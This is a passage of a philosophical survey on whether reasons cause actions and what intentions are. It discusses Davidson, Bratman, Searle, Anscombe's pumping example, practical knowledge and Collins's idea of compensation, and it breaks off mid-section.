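He still believed that reasons are causes, but some of his critics think he should have given this up too. George Wilson says that the difficulties with deviant chains point to "a global breakdown in the whole project of reduction", and Scott Sehon also thinks they show that causalists have failed to reduce explanation by purposes to causal explanation.

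Barry distinguishes two claims. The first is that explaining an action by someone's purposes is a causal explanation. The second is that we can define purposes in terms that do not involve purposes. Only the first is causalism. Davidson accepted the first and, on Barry's reading, rejected the second, and these positions are consistent.

The sunburn example supports Barry. Suppose sunlight passes through a bottle and sets fire to a tent, and the fire burns the camper's back. The sun caused the burn, but it is not a sunburn, because the sun has to cause a burn in the right way for it to be a sunburn. People knew that the sun causes sunburn long before anyone could say what the right way was. Similarly, Ana's desire may have produced her walk even if we cannot say how it has to do so.

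Löhrer might reply that "in the right way" is a normative phrase and has no place in a causal explanation. Causal relations either hold or do not, he says, and a chain can be "deviant" only by comparison with what somebody intended or expected. But the route by which the sun burned the camper is "wrong" only in the sense that it is not what we mean by "sunburn", and this does not make sunburn normative. Sunburn does differ from intentional action in that we can now describe the right way in terms of radiation and skin, without using the word "sunburn". Nobody has done this for intentional action, and most attempts come back to what the agent is trying to bring about.

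Whether this is circular depends on whether we can understand desires without understanding action. Melden argued that we cannot, because a desire to raise one's arm makes no sense to someone who has no idea what it is to *do* something. This argument works better against defining action in terms of desires than it did against the claim that desires cause actions. If Melden was right, causalists can still say that Ana's desire for bread made her walk, but they cannot use her desire to explain what it is to have an end without assuming that we already understand action.

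Non-causalists also have a version of the problem. Barry claims that every case of causal deviance is also a case in which someone's goals explain a result, but not in the right way. His general argument for this is weak, because it assumes that whatever an intention causes is explained by the agent's goals. A non-causalist can deny that the climber's hands opened for any purpose. But the free throw is a fair example. Andy threw the ball in order to score, and it went in, so a non-causalist also has to explain why he did not score intentionally.

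### Would it be a coincidence?

Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, thinks that non-causalists have answered Davidson's challenge well enough, and that causalism needs a better argument. People often do what they have reason to do. If we know that Ana wants bread and thinks the bakery is open, we can predict better than chance that she will go there. Capraru argues that this regular match between reasons and actions is easy to explain if reasons tend to cause actions, but otherwise looks like a huge coincidence.

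Wilson holds that it is a basic fact about agents that they would not even try to do something without some objective in view. Capraru answers that human rationality does not look like a basic fact, because people are rational at some times and not at others, and there are reasons for the difference. Someone short of sleep, for example, may eat a whole meringue pie meant for guests, then behave sensibly the next day after a good night's rest.

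Non-causalists might say that a common cause produces both our reasons and our actions, much as Leibniz thought God had arranged for minds and bodies to stay coordinated. Capraru thinks this is possible but much less simple than saying that reasons cause actions. Non-causalists might also say that our intentions cause our actions and that we form our intentions "in the light of" our reasons. But then they need to explain why intentions regularly match reasons, and if they say that reasons cause intentions, they have accepted a causal account.

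I think this argument makes it very likely that people's reasons are among the causes of what they do. It does less to show that causing the action is what *makes* something the reason for it, which is the stronger claim that Davidson's challenge was about. A non-causalist could accept that Al's wish for revenge helped move the mower, and still hold that he mowed *for* revenge because his action was directed at it. Capraru replies that it would then be a second coincidence that the reasons people act for are always the ones that cause their actions. But this may be no coincidence, since perhaps nobody can direct an action at an end unless wanting that end influences what they do, just as nobody can steer a boat with a rudder that has no effect on its course.

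Melden's point about meaning suggests another answer. If part of wanting bread is being inclined to go and get it, it is no surprise that people who want bread often do. But a cause is still needed. It is part of the meaning of "soluble" that soluble things dissolve in water, yet sugar's crystal structure is what makes it dissolve. If wanting bread is an inclination of this sort, there should also be something about Ana, before she leaves the house, that makes her go.

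## What makes a mental state an intention or an act of will?

Causalists say that mental states cause Ana to act. If they also want to do without final causes, they have to say what those states are without mentioning ends. Otherwise their account still relies on ends to describe her mental states, even if it no longer uses them to describe her action.

Suppose Ana has a toothache, and on Monday she decides to see the dentist on Thursday. On Tuesday she does nothing about it, but she still intends to go. Since there is no action on Tuesday to redescribe, this is a counterexample to Davidson's 1963 view that to mention someone's intention is only to redescribe their action in terms of the reason for it. Davidson (1978) takes up the problem with the example of someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never deliberates about it or does anything towards it. He calls this "pure intending"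 and wants to explain it without "mysterious acts of the will".

### Wanting to go and expecting to go

Perhaps Ana intends to go to the dentist if she wants to go and believes that she will. But her belief might not depend on her desire. She might believe that she will go only because her sister has promised to drag her there. Wayne Davis therefore required that the belief be based on the desire, so that Ana expects to go because she wants to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* objects that, on this account, the desire gets Ana to the dentist and the belief is only her prediction that it will.

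*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu 2013) defends another version, on which an intention is a desire for something together with a belief about how to get it. Ana wants to be rid of her toothache and believes that the dentist can cure it. But she already had that desire and that belief on Sunday, before she had decided to go. Sinhababu could answer that on Sunday her dread of the drill was stronger than her desire. But even if the dread had been weaker, she might still have put off deciding. Bratman argues that even a person's strongest desire is not yet a commitment to act, and this seems right about Ana on Sunday.

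### A verdict in favour of going

In Davidson's later view, to intend something is to judge it desirable without qualification. When Ana wants to see the dentist, she judges that going is desirable in one respect, since it would stop the pain. She may also judge that it is undesirable in another, since it will be expensive. Once she intends to go, she judges without qualification that going is desirable. In *Davidson on Pure Intending*, Hossein Khani interprets Davidson as holding that intention is a distinct state that we cannot reduce to others.

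Bratman objects that people can decide between options they think equally good. Suppose the dentist offers Ana nine o'clock or ten, and she has no preference. If an intention is a judgement that one option is *better* than the rest, she can't form one. If it is a judgement that an option is *no worse* than the rest, she intends to come at nine and also at ten, though she knows she can have only one appointment. Eugene Chislenko has suggested that people in her position can drift until one option stands out. This might work for identical options, where any small advantage breaks the tie, but it works less well if Ana has to choose between a gentle dentist across town and a brusque one next door. She may think neither is better, and still think so after learning that the gentle one is slightly cheaper.

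People also act against their own judgement. Davidson's answer was that a smoker who decides not to quit judges quitting better in the light of everything he has considered, but judges smoking better without qualification. Few philosophers have accepted this, since it seems possible to judge quitting better without qualification and still light another cigarette. *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010) objects to the form Davidson gives the judgement. If someone asks Ana what she is up to, she expresses her intention by saying "I'm going to the dentist", which describes what she is doing, not how desirable it is.

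### Settling the matter

Bratman thinks Davidson overlooked what intentions do between the decision and the action. Once Ana intends to see the dentist at nine on Thursday, she stops debating whether to go, unless something changes, and starts working out how. She asks for the morning off, looks up bus times and turns down an invitation to breakfast. When Thursday comes, her intention will make her go if nothing interferes, whereas a desire would only be one influence among several.

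In Bratman's theory, intentions have to fit together because they are parts of plans. Ana can reasonably *want* to be at both the dentist's and the breakfast, even if she knows that they clash, but it would be irrational to *intend* both. It would also be irrational to intend to go to the dentist's, believe that she must catch the bus to get there, and not intend to catch it. She can fix this by deciding to catch the bus or by giving up the appointment.

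Bratman defended these demands by arguing that people who meet them get more of what they want in the long run. Critics replied with a dilemma. If having a plan gives Ana a reason to carry it out, a foolish decision to see a quack could justify itself. If it gives her no reason, the theory requires her to stick to plans she may have good reason to drop. Bratman has since argued that consistency also matters to people's ability to govern their own lives, but philosophers still disagree about whether this is enough to justify the demands.

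One of Bratman's own examples limits what his theory can tell us about ends. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the machines are linked so that nobody can hit both. With skill and effort, the player hits the first target. Bratman says that the player hit it intentionally. But the player was trying just as hard to hit the second, so if they intended to hit one, they intended to hit both. Intending both would have been irrational, yet the strategy was sensible. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, and that a desire to hit the target guided the player's hand without being an intention.

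But hitting the first target was surely one of the player's ends. So if Bratman is right, people can have ends they do not intend to achieve, and a theory of plans does not explain what it is to have an end. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that the player did intend to hit both targets and that the rule against inconsistent intentions has exceptions. Hugh McCann thought Bratman's solution required too many states that resemble intentions.

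### Intentions that mention themselves

John Searle distinguished the intention Ana has on Monday from the "intention in action" she has while walking to the dentist's. Often people have only an intention in action, as when they wave to someone without planning to. Searle also thought that an intention represents itself as the cause of the action. On his view, Ana intends that *this very intention* make her go.

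Searle's view sounds odd, but it explains how someone can do what she intended without carrying out her intention. Suppose Ana intends to go to the dentist's at nine on Thursday for an appointment. She forgets the appointment, but goes there at that time to collect her nephew. Searle can say that she has not carried out her intention because it did not bring her there.

The theory seems to require too much of small children, who can intend to grab a biscuit without having any thoughts about their intentions. It also doesn't rule out deviant causal chains, since Robyn's intention to wave did cause her hand to move, by making her nervous. Adding "in the right way" to what the intention represents would only restate the problem.

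### Expecting to go because one has decided to

People usually express an intention in the same words as a prediction. For example, Ana says "I'm going to the dentist on Thursday", and it would be strange for her to say "I intend to go, but I might not." J. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya think this is because an intention involves a belief about what one is doing or will do.

But Ana also believes that she will wince when she sees the drill, and she doesn't intend to. In his early work, Velleman defined an intention as a self-fulfilling expectation that the person forms out of a desire for it to come true. He thought that such expectations move people because people want to know what they are doing. On this view, Ana goes to the dentist partly because otherwise she would not be doing what she expected. Bratman objected that this desire would also make her conform to her other expectations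 about herself, so if she expected to trip over a step, she would have a motive to trip. Setiya instead says that a belief is an intention if it can guide and motivate what the person does. Ana's belief that she will wince does not guide her wincing.

Some intentions don't seem to involve such a belief. If Ana often forgets appointments, she may intend to go to the dentist without being at all sure that she will. Setiya replies that forming the intention at least makes her more confident than she would be otherwise. Paul Grice raised another problem. Ana has no evidence that she will go until she has decided to, so it looks as though she believes it because she wants it to be true, which Grice called "licensed wishful thinking". Setiya answers that we don't need prior evidence for beliefs about actions that we know how to perform. Ana knows how to get to the dentist's, but she would need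 prior evidence to reasonably believe that she was about to jump a canyon.

### The shopping list

Most of these theories rely on a difference between states that record how things are and states that change them. Anscombe illustrated it with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If he buys margarine and the detective writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. Later philosophers said that the two lists have different "directions of fit", and that beliefs are like the detective's list and desires like the shopper's.

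Michael Smith tried to explain this in terms of dispositions, without metaphors. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception that it is not so. A desire that it be so tends to survive that perception, and disposes the person to bring it about. If Ana believes that her tooth is sound and an X-ray then shows a hole, she will probably stop believing it, but if she wants a sound tooth, she will still want one after seeing the hole and may go to the dentist.

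Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give several counterexamples. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. Nothing Jim sees makes him doubt that two and two are four. Sue wants her football team to win, but stops wanting it whenever they start to lose. We might answer the driver example by saying that beliefs disappear only when people accept what they seem to see. But to accept that there is a puddle is to *believe* that there is one, so this would define belief in terms of belief.

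Smith's account also seems to fit some states that are not desires. Someone who is afraid of blushing may blush because of that fear. Her fear lasts while she is not blushing, and it disposes her to blush, but she does not want to blush. If she did, she would also do other things she thought would make her blush, such as remembering embarrassing moments. So we have to add that a desire disposes people to do what they *believe* will satisfy it.

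Some philosophers prefer to say that beliefs *should* fit the world and that the world should fit our desires. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) defends a version of this view. Sobel and Copp object that it gets the explanation backwards. They argue that beliefs answer to evidence because of what beliefs already are, just as a killing is wrong because of the kind of killing it is.

Others doubt that desire is the right counterpart of belief. Miracchi and Carter, in *Refitting the Mirrors*, report that Timothy Williamson now treats intention as the counterpart, because practical reasoning starts from desires and ends in intentions. He treats a desire as a belief that something would be good. Frost (2012) thinks the whole comparison depends on a symmetry that does not exist, and calls direction of fit "a hopeless idea".

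### Do "function" and "aim" mention ends?

Theories of intention often use words such as "function", "control", "guide" and "aim". If these words refer to purposes, the theories still rely on ends. A function seems to be what something is *for*, and controlling something seems to mean steering it towards a goal.

Causalists answer that these words only describe causes and effects. The function of an intention is its causal role, meaning what typically produces it and what it typically produces in combination with other states. Ana's decision on Monday produced her intention, which lasts until Thursday, stops her from making conflicting plans and, combined with her belief about the bus, makes her walk to the bus stop. We can say all this without saying what any of it is for. Similarly, saying that a belief aims at truth may only mean that evidence against it tends to remove it.

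Some of these effects are things that Ana *does*, which brings back Melden's worry about defining action in terms of states that we can't understand without understanding action. Many causalists reply that we can define beliefs, desires, intentions and actions together, by how they affect one another. The rules of chess define kings, bishops and moves together in this way, and the definitions aren't circular. Sobel and Copp, who reject direction of fit, think that a more complicated theory of this kind might succeed. But it would still have to deal with deviant chains.

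Intentions can also fail. Suppose Ana intends to floss every night and hardly ever does. Causalists can still count this as an intention, because it is the same kind of state as other people's intentions, which usually lead to action. It is harder for them to explain why Ana's failure to floss is a mistake. An intention's causal role is a matter of what usually happens, and doing something unusual is not in itself a mistake. One could appeal to the function that intentions acquired through natural selection, but that would again explain one kind of end by another.

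### Volitions

Ana is in bed and intends to get up now. She knows how to, but she doesn't. *On Not Getting Out of Bed* argues that people do fail to act on their present intentions in this way, and considers six explanations of why such failures are irrational. One is a form of volitionalism, the view that actions involve a special act of will, or volition. On this view, Ana lacks the act of will that would get her out of bed.

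Aquinas saw the will mainly as an inclination, but in the early modern period it became common to say that actions differ from other events because desires or acts of will cause them. Several recent philosophers have revived the idea of volitions. Carl Ginet thinks that a volition is a mental act that feels like something we do rather than something that happens to us. McCann thinks that volitions are the basic actions by which we perform all the others. Jonathan Lowe thinks that persons themselves are causes and move their bodies by willing.

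Huoranszki (2023), in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, describes a case that volitionist theories seem to explain well. When a neurologist taps a patient's knee, the patient's leg goes up, but he has not raised it intentionally. A volitionist can say that this is because the patient did not will the movement.

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), made fun of volitions by pointing out that nobody ever claims to have performed two slow and difficult ones before lunch. His best-known argument against them is a dilemma:

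1. Suppose that what people do is intentional only if an act of will produces it.
2. An act of will is either something that people do or something that merely happens to them.
3. If they do it, it needs another act of will to produce it, which needs another, and so on without end.
4. If it merely happens to them, it cannot explain why the movement that follows is something they did intentionally.

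Volitionists can say that only *bodily* actions need an act of will to produce them. Volitions may be actions by nature, as McCann and Ginet think, or because the person causes them directly. This stops the regress, but it leaves volitions as actions that the theory does not explain, and a critic might ask why raising an arm could not be an action in the same way. Volitionists might also reject the fourth step. Ana's toothache merely happened to her, and so perhaps did her wish to be rid of it. Causalists think that such a wish can still help to make her trip to the dentist intentional, so volitions that merely happen might also help to make actions intentional.

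Some philosophers identify willing with trying. William James described a patient with no feeling in his hand who, with his eyes shut, was convinced he had moved it when somebody was holding it still. He had tried to move it, and it seems he could only have done so inwardly. Huoranszki accepts this but doubts that every action begins with an inner attempt. When a man moves his finger to flip a switch and turn on a light, he tries to do all three. It would be strange if he performed three mental acts before his finger moved. Huoranszki thinks the man's trying to turn on the light normally just is his flipping the switch.

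### What can someone will to do?

Huoranszki's main argument against volitions is independent of Ryle's regress and starts from the fact that an act of will can have many effects. If Ana wills to open her mouth for the dentist, her mouth may open, her heart may race and her hands may tremble. The volitionist must explain why only the first is intentional, and the obvious answer is that it is the only one she willed.

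Huoranszki then argues that people can will only to do things intentionally. Ana can will to move a table, but she can't will *that the table move*. Making it move that way would be magic. Nor can she will a knee reflex, or will to do something by accident. So volitions cannot explain what makes an action intentional, because what a person wills is already an intentional action.

The table example shows that Ana wills an action, but it is less clear that what she wills has to be an *intentional* action. She can move a table by accident, by bumping into it, so the phrase "move the table" doesn't imply a purpose. She can't will to move it by accident, but that may only be because anything she does by willing it is no accident, whatever she had in mind.

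Ginet and George Wilson similarly objected that theories defining intentional action by means of intentions are circular. The encyclopedia answers that people can do what they intend without doing it intentionally. For example, someone who intends to be smiling may already be smiling involuntarily. It also suggests that the circle may be harmless, since "intentional" would appear only in the description of what the person has in mind. Similarly, people's belief that banknotes are money helps to make them money, even though the word "money" appears in the description of that belief.

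Causalists who only want to deny that ends exist outside the mind could accept this reply, as Spinoza might have. It is less useful to those who want to explain what it is to act for an end, because they would also have to explain how Ana can *think* of acting for an end. Huoranszki argues that nobody could consciously control their actions without already understanding actions in terms of their ends.

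He also doubts that acting for an end requires having any such thought. He says a toddler can try to walk to her mother before she can think of what she is doing as "walking to her mother". If he is right, she has an end that does not come from any intention or volition of hers. Causalists would have to find some simpler state in her that represents getting to her mother, or deny that she is walking there intentionally.

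## What did Anscombe put in place of mental causes?

Huoranszki's toddler has an end before she can think about what she is doing, and anyone watching can see what it is. Elizabeth Anscombe thought an account of intention should start from what we can see people doing. In a passage Holton quotes in *Anscombe II*, she says we are tempted to look for intentions only in people's minds and to consider their physical actions last. So *Intention* explains intentional action by starting from the question "Why are you doing that?" and the ways people answer it, not from desires and beliefs.

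### The question "Why?"

According to Anscombe, an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. But anyone who is puzzled by "intentional" will probably be puzzled by "reason for acting" too. So Anscombe tried to clarify this sense by asking which answers show that the question doesn't apply.

Suppose a man is sawing a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that". He would not reject the question of why he is sawing a plank, because his action is intentional under that description but not under the other.

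People also reject the question when they moved involuntarily. Anscombe could not simply call these movements involuntary, because that word needs explaining as much as "intentional" does, so she used the idea of knowledge without observation. People usually know where their legs are without looking or going by a sensation such as a tingle in the knee. Someone dropping off to sleep may likewise know without observation that his body has just jerked, but he does not know in this way what made it jerk.

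If a sudden noise startles Ana and she knocks a cup off the table, she knows at once why it happened, but she did not do it on purpose. Anscombe called this "mental causality", and by a mental cause she meant something a person sees, hears, feels or thinks of that leads to an action or feeling. Merely citing a mental cause does not give a reason for acting, and neither does citing evidence. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009) gives the example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". He is making a prediction if he explains that he has failed all the others, but expressing an intention if he explains that he wants to annoy his parents.

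Anscombe thought that three kinds of answer do give reasons:

- Something in the past, as when a man kills someone because "he killed my brother".
- An interpretation of the action, such as "I did it out of friendship".
- Something in the future, as when a man on the stairs says that he is going to fetch his camera.

Only the man on the stairs mentions an end beyond what he is already doing. The avenger may want nothing further from the killing. But his brother's death is in the past, like the noise that startled Ana, so Anscombe had to explain why it is not just a mental cause. She answered that the avenger thinks of the death as a harm and of his own action as doing harm, whereas Ana needs no such thoughts to be startled. She admitted that the distinction is not always sharp. If I put something down "because he told me to", it may be unclear whether I am giving a reason or a cause.

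Scholars disagree about how much of this conflicts with causalism. Speaks points out that a reason could be a cause without being a mental cause in Anscombe's narrow sense. For example, a desire for apples might lead someone to get some without ever coming to mind. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, reads Anscombe as holding that reasons are not causes at all. This reading seems right, since Anscombe's own summary states that "A motive is not a cause at all". But Speaks is right that the differences between avengers and startled people do not prove that reasons are not causes.

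### The man at the pump

Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house belong to a murderous government. In one version, the man says that he is only doing his job. Suppose instead that he wants them dead, and that we keep asking him why he is doing what he is doing. He can give a series of descriptions:

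1. He is moving his arm up and down.
2. He is operating the pump.
3. He is replenishing the house's water supply.
4. He is poisoning the inhabitants.

In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm to operate a pump, operates the pump to replenish a house's water supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the inhabitants. Anscombe held that he performs one action, which has four descriptions. Given a working pump and a poisoned source, moving his arm *is* poisoning the inhabitants. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares such an action to a set of Russian dolls. Within the action, he says, asking *why* someone is doing something is the same as asking *what* they are doing.

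Other descriptions of the man's action may be true, for example that he is making the pump click or casting a shadow on some rocks. But he is not moving his arm in order to do either. The clicking and the shadow are side effects, like the wear on Ana's shoes, so these descriptions have no place in the series.

The series also ends. The man hopes that good people will take over the government and eventually create a utopia, but he has no real idea how they would do it. On Millgram's reading, the man's action extends only as far as he understands how one thing will lead to another, so he is bringing about a change of government by moving his arm, but not a utopia.

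Anscombe's explanation of the pumping does not need any event that came before it, whereas Buridan explained the old woman's walk to church by a desire that made her go. The man may have pumped so often that he is thinking about his dinner while he does it. Anscombe wrote that Aristotle's examples of practical reasoning would be absurd as descriptions of what goes through people's minds. In a passage that Holton quotes, she says they describe "an order which is there whenever actions are done with intentions", and she found the same order in the pumping.

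She also denied that the man could settle his intention by an inner act. Otherwise he could avoid being a murderer by telling himself that he was only earning his pay. As Speaks notes, someone might say such words to himself as a joke. Anscombe wrote the book while she was opposing Oxford's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Japan, and the philosopher Rachael Wiseman connects the book to that dispute.

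Her more general argument is that nothing added to a movement could make it intentional:

1. Suppose that some extra feature, such as a mental state, makes a movement intentional.
2. A movement is intentional only under certain descriptions, so the feature would have to determine which ones.
3. But if the feature is separate from what is going on, it would be a lucky accident if it picked out descriptions that fit.
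4. So no extra feature makes a movement intentional.

Causalists can reject the third step. If someone chops vegetables, the intention that guides the chopping has to fit the chopping, so we need not worry that it might be an intention to join the army. Millgram admits that causalists can reply this way, but thinks the pumping example makes the reply irrelevant. The intention is the form of the action, and mental states at most produce that form.

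This seems too quick, because the man could move his arm in exactly the same way without knowing about the poison, and then he would not be moving it in order to poison anyone. So something about him helps determine which descriptions belong in the series, and a causalist can say it is his desires and beliefs. Anscombe explains well how ends are related to movements, but her argument does not show that mental causes have no part in relating them.

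### Explaining a part by the whole

The American philosopher Michael Thompson developed Anscombe's idea in *Life and Action* (2008). Suppose someone asks Ana why she is crossing the road, and she says "I'm walking to the bakery." She explains crossing the road as part of something larger she is doing, without mentioning a desire or a belief. Thompson called explanations like this "naive". He thought that when people say "because I want to", they are also relating what they are doing to a larger action, though perhaps one that has hardly begun.

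This helps with Scotus's problem about ends that do not yet exist. Ana has not yet bought any bread, but her trip to buy it is already under way when she crosses the road. The explanation also works if she fails because the bakery is closed, since she was still on her way to buy bread.

But her steps would look the same if she were going to see the friend who lives opposite. They are part of a trip to buy bread only because she is taking them in order to buy bread. If ends are basic, this is no objection to Thompson. But a causalist who asks what makes her steps part of one trip and not another still has no answer.

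Thompson's account also fits some intentions better than others. If Ana asks for Thursday morning off because she is going to the dentist, she has begun to carry out her plan. But the man who intends to build a squirrel house has done nothing yet, not even planning, and it is hard to say what is under way except the intention itself.

Millgram reports that, on Thompson's view, every action has further actions as parts, without limit. This is plausible for a long walk, since Ana walks to the corner because she is walking to the bakery. But she does not seem to do something on purpose in every thousandth of a second. Anscombe's account does not require actions to divide without limit. In a later example of hers, someone puts ink on paper, and in doing so signs a petition and keeps a promise. Signing the petition and keeping the promise are wider descriptions of what the person is doing, not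 later stages of it.

### Practical knowledge

The pumping man does not need to look at his arm to find out that he is pumping. Anscombe held that people know what they are doing intentionally, and why they are doing it, without observation. She called this "practical knowledge".

Anscombe thought that there is only one thing to know, what the man is doing, and that he knows it in a different way from an onlooker. One might object that he would have to look to find out whether any water was reaching the house. She rejected the tempting reply that he knows two things, his intention directly and what is happening by observation.

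Anscombe borrowed from Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas other knowledge comes from the things known. Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* traces the idea back to Aristotle's discussion of how thought moves people. Anscombe's example is someone who directs a building project without seeing it. A visitor knows what the building is like by looking at it, but the building is like that because of what the director knows. If the builders put a window in the wrong place, the mistake is in what they did, not in what the director thought, as with a shopper who buys margarine when his list says butter.

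Anscombe was a critic of mental causes, yet she called knowledge a cause. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, explains that she meant mainly a formal cause, which makes a thing what it is. The man's arm movements are a case of replenishing the water supply partly because he understands them that way. But Schwenkler's chapter *Practical Knowledge* argues that she also meant an efficient cause. The building project supports this reading, because the director's orders do get the house built. If he is right, Anscombe counted the mind among the efficient causes of action. She still denied that being an efficient cause is what makes something a person's reason.

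Anscombe wrote that the agent's knowledge "would have been the same" if the action had failed, as when the director's orders go wrong or a hole in the pipe keeps water from reaching the house. Chumiao Chen defends this remark, arguing that otherwise we could not understand how practical knowledge is the cause of what it understands. But nobody can know that he is filling a cistern if he is not. It seems better to say that his *thought* would have been the same, and that it is knowledge only if things go as he thinks. The thought could guide what he does in either case.

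Anscombe also said that a fact like this does not contradict an intention in the way that an opposing intention does. If I say that I am going to bed at midnight, the person who really contradicts me is the one who says "You won't, for I am going to stop you". Millgram suggests that this is because a man who learns about the hole can mend the pipe, carry the water in a bucket, or poison the milk instead, so he need not give up his intention. But even if he keeps his intention, his earlier belief that he was filling the cistern was false.

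Davidson objected that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, calls this the most influential criticism of Anscombe's thesis. Davidson imagined someone who presses hard on a page, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. The person does not know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making the copies intentionally.

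According to Kietzmann, Thompson replies that practical knowledge is about an action in progress. Someone can truly say "I am making ten copies" even if the first attempt fails, as long as he can try again. Kietzmann admits that this does not help if the agent has only one chance, but thinks such cases are marginal. But they seem fairly common. A footballer who scores from a penalty does so intentionally, even if she had serious doubts that she would.

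A weaker claim, which Speaks takes from Setiya, is that anyone who acts intentionally does *something* that they believe they are doing. The copier believes that he is pressing on the page, and the footballer believes that she is kicking the ball. This claim is much safer, but we cannot use it to determine *which* of a person's actions are intentional. A man who unintentionally alerts a burglar by turning on the light also does something he believes he is doing, since he believes he is turning on the light.

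People can also be wrong about *why* they are acting. If Davidson's poisoner wrongly believes that he is acting out of mercy, he has an end that is not part of his practical knowledge. Speaks sees no way to answer such cases of self-deception. These cases suggest that people usually know their own ends without observation, but that having an end does not consist in knowing it.

### Doing something for no reason

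If someone asks Ana why she is drumming her fingers on the table, she may say "No reason." Anscombe said that this answer does not reject the question. If I ask how much money you have in your pocket and you say "None", you have answered me.

In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien argues that the comparison fails. Zero is an amount, so it answers "How much money?", but "No reason" does not give a reason, so it does not answer "Why?" Instead, it corrects the assumption that there was a reason, just as "I didn't steal the tarts!" corrects the assumption behind "Why did you steal the tarts?" O'Brien concludes that the question "Why?" does not apply to some intentional actions.

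One reply is that Anscombe never said the question "Why?" must have an answer, only that it must apply. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* attributes this point to Richard Moran and Martin Stone. We could use practical knowledge to say when the question applies. Ana knows that she is drumming her fingers and that she is not doing it for anything further, whereas someone who says "I didn't realise I was doing that" did not know he was doing it. O'Brien objects that practical knowledge would then explain what is intentional, and the question would be redundant. This is a fair objection to using the question as a test, but it is less serious if we see the question as a way of finding out what someone knows about their own action.

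We could also say that "Why?" applies to *typical* intentional actions. O'Brien answers that we ask people for their reasons for beliefs and preferences too, because rational adults usually have reasons for them. So we may learn more from the question about rational adults than about action. But when we ask people why they believe something, we expect evidence, and Anscombe explicitly distinguished evidence from reasons for acting.

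Speaks also objects that her test lets in too much. Someone who falls over because he is dizzy may know, without observation, both that he is falling and why. But he is not falling intentionally. This refutes the view that an action is intentional whenever we know in this way what we are doing and why. It does not refute Anscombe's list of reasons, because "I'm dizzy" does not mention an aim, interpret the fall, or present it as doing good or harm. So the list, not the special kind of knowledge, has to exclude the fall, and we may wonder what the three kinds of answer have in common. (Anscombe thought that we can always ask what is desirable about the thing someone wants, but this raises the separate question whether ends must seem good.)

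If some intentional actions are done for no reason, acting intentionally does not always require an end beyond the action. Speaks questions Anscombe's argument that intentional actions could not all be done for no reason. People who only ever answered "no reason" might lack the concept of intentional action, but Anscombe needs a further argument to show that they would never act intentionally.

Millgram adds that people can organise what they do without aiming at anything further. Children avoid the cracks in the pavement and chant that stepping on one will break their mother's back. They have adopted a rule about where to put their feet, but they don't think they are protecting her.

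### Animals and forms of description

Anscombe was willing to say that animals have intentions, although they cannot express them. She thought it natural to ask why a cat is crouching and creeping along, and to answer that it is stalking a bird, even though the cat cannot answer the question itself.

If "Why?" is a question that the agent must be able to accept or reject, it doesn't apply to a cat. But if an observer can answer it for the cat, an animal can do one thing in order to do another without being able to say so. Cats may also have a simple kind of practical knowledge, but Anscombe's main evidence for practical knowledge in people is that they can say what they are doing and why without observing themselves. Cats give us no such evidence.

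The cat also helps us understand her claim that "intentional" refers to "a form of description of events". Her claim could suggest that ends exist only in our descriptions, just as the hunter we see in a group of stars exists only in how we see them. When a man hands two pieces of paper to a clerk, for example, we say that he is paying his gas bill, though a list of his movements would not mention any bill.

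Anscombe cannot have meant that ends exist only in our descriptions. If they did, the pumping man could change his intention by choosing a kinder description. It would also make no sense to say that the mistake was in what he did and not in what he thought, since what he did could not fall short of an end that existed only in our way of talking. And the cat was stalking the bird whether or not anyone described it. So the *form* she was talking about is a real order in what people and animals do, which our descriptions can get right or wrong. Singh likewise reads her as saying that we do not add an interpretation to an action from outside.

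Anscombe is committed to real ends in action, but only in a modest sense. The end of the man's pumping is to poison the inhabitants, and he is already poisoning them. Nothing in the example requires the water, the pump or his arm to have an end apart from his use of them. A causalist could agree that this order of means and ends is real and say that the man's desires and beliefs cause it.

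## Is explanation by purposes irreducible?

A causalist can agree with Anscombe that the man at the pump moves his arm in order to poison the household, and add that his wish to kill them causes the movement. Non-causalists reject this second claim. Most of them accept that nerves and muscles produce the movement, but they deny that a list of causes, whether brain events or desires, could convey the same thing as "in order to poison them".

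Some of their evidence is that nobody has written such a list that excludes cases like the nervous climber, but that may only mean the list is hard to write. So several non-causalists have tried to say what we learn from an explanation by purposes if we don't learn about causes.

### The helmsman

In 1984 the philosopher Arthur Collins proposed that explaining something by its purpose gives information about its outcome. His model was the way a body keeps its temperature steady. People sweat when it is hot and shiver when it is cold, so what the body does varies with the weather while its temperature hardly changes. Collins called this compensation. A helmsman also compensates, turning the wheel as the wind shifts so that the boat stays on course.

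Most actions, such as turning on a light, do not require continual correction the way steering does. But as Grigore (2022) explains in *Explaining Actions*, Collins thought that when we say a man flipped a switch in order to light the room, we still imply that he would have compensated by doing something else if the switch had failed. Collins did not deny that such a man usually wants light, or even that this want may help produce the action, but he thought it has no part in the explanation. In his view, philosophers had confused how people are able to give reasons with what they say about an action when they give one.

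This fits Ana, who would go round roadworks to reach the bakery but would do nothing to wear down her shoes.

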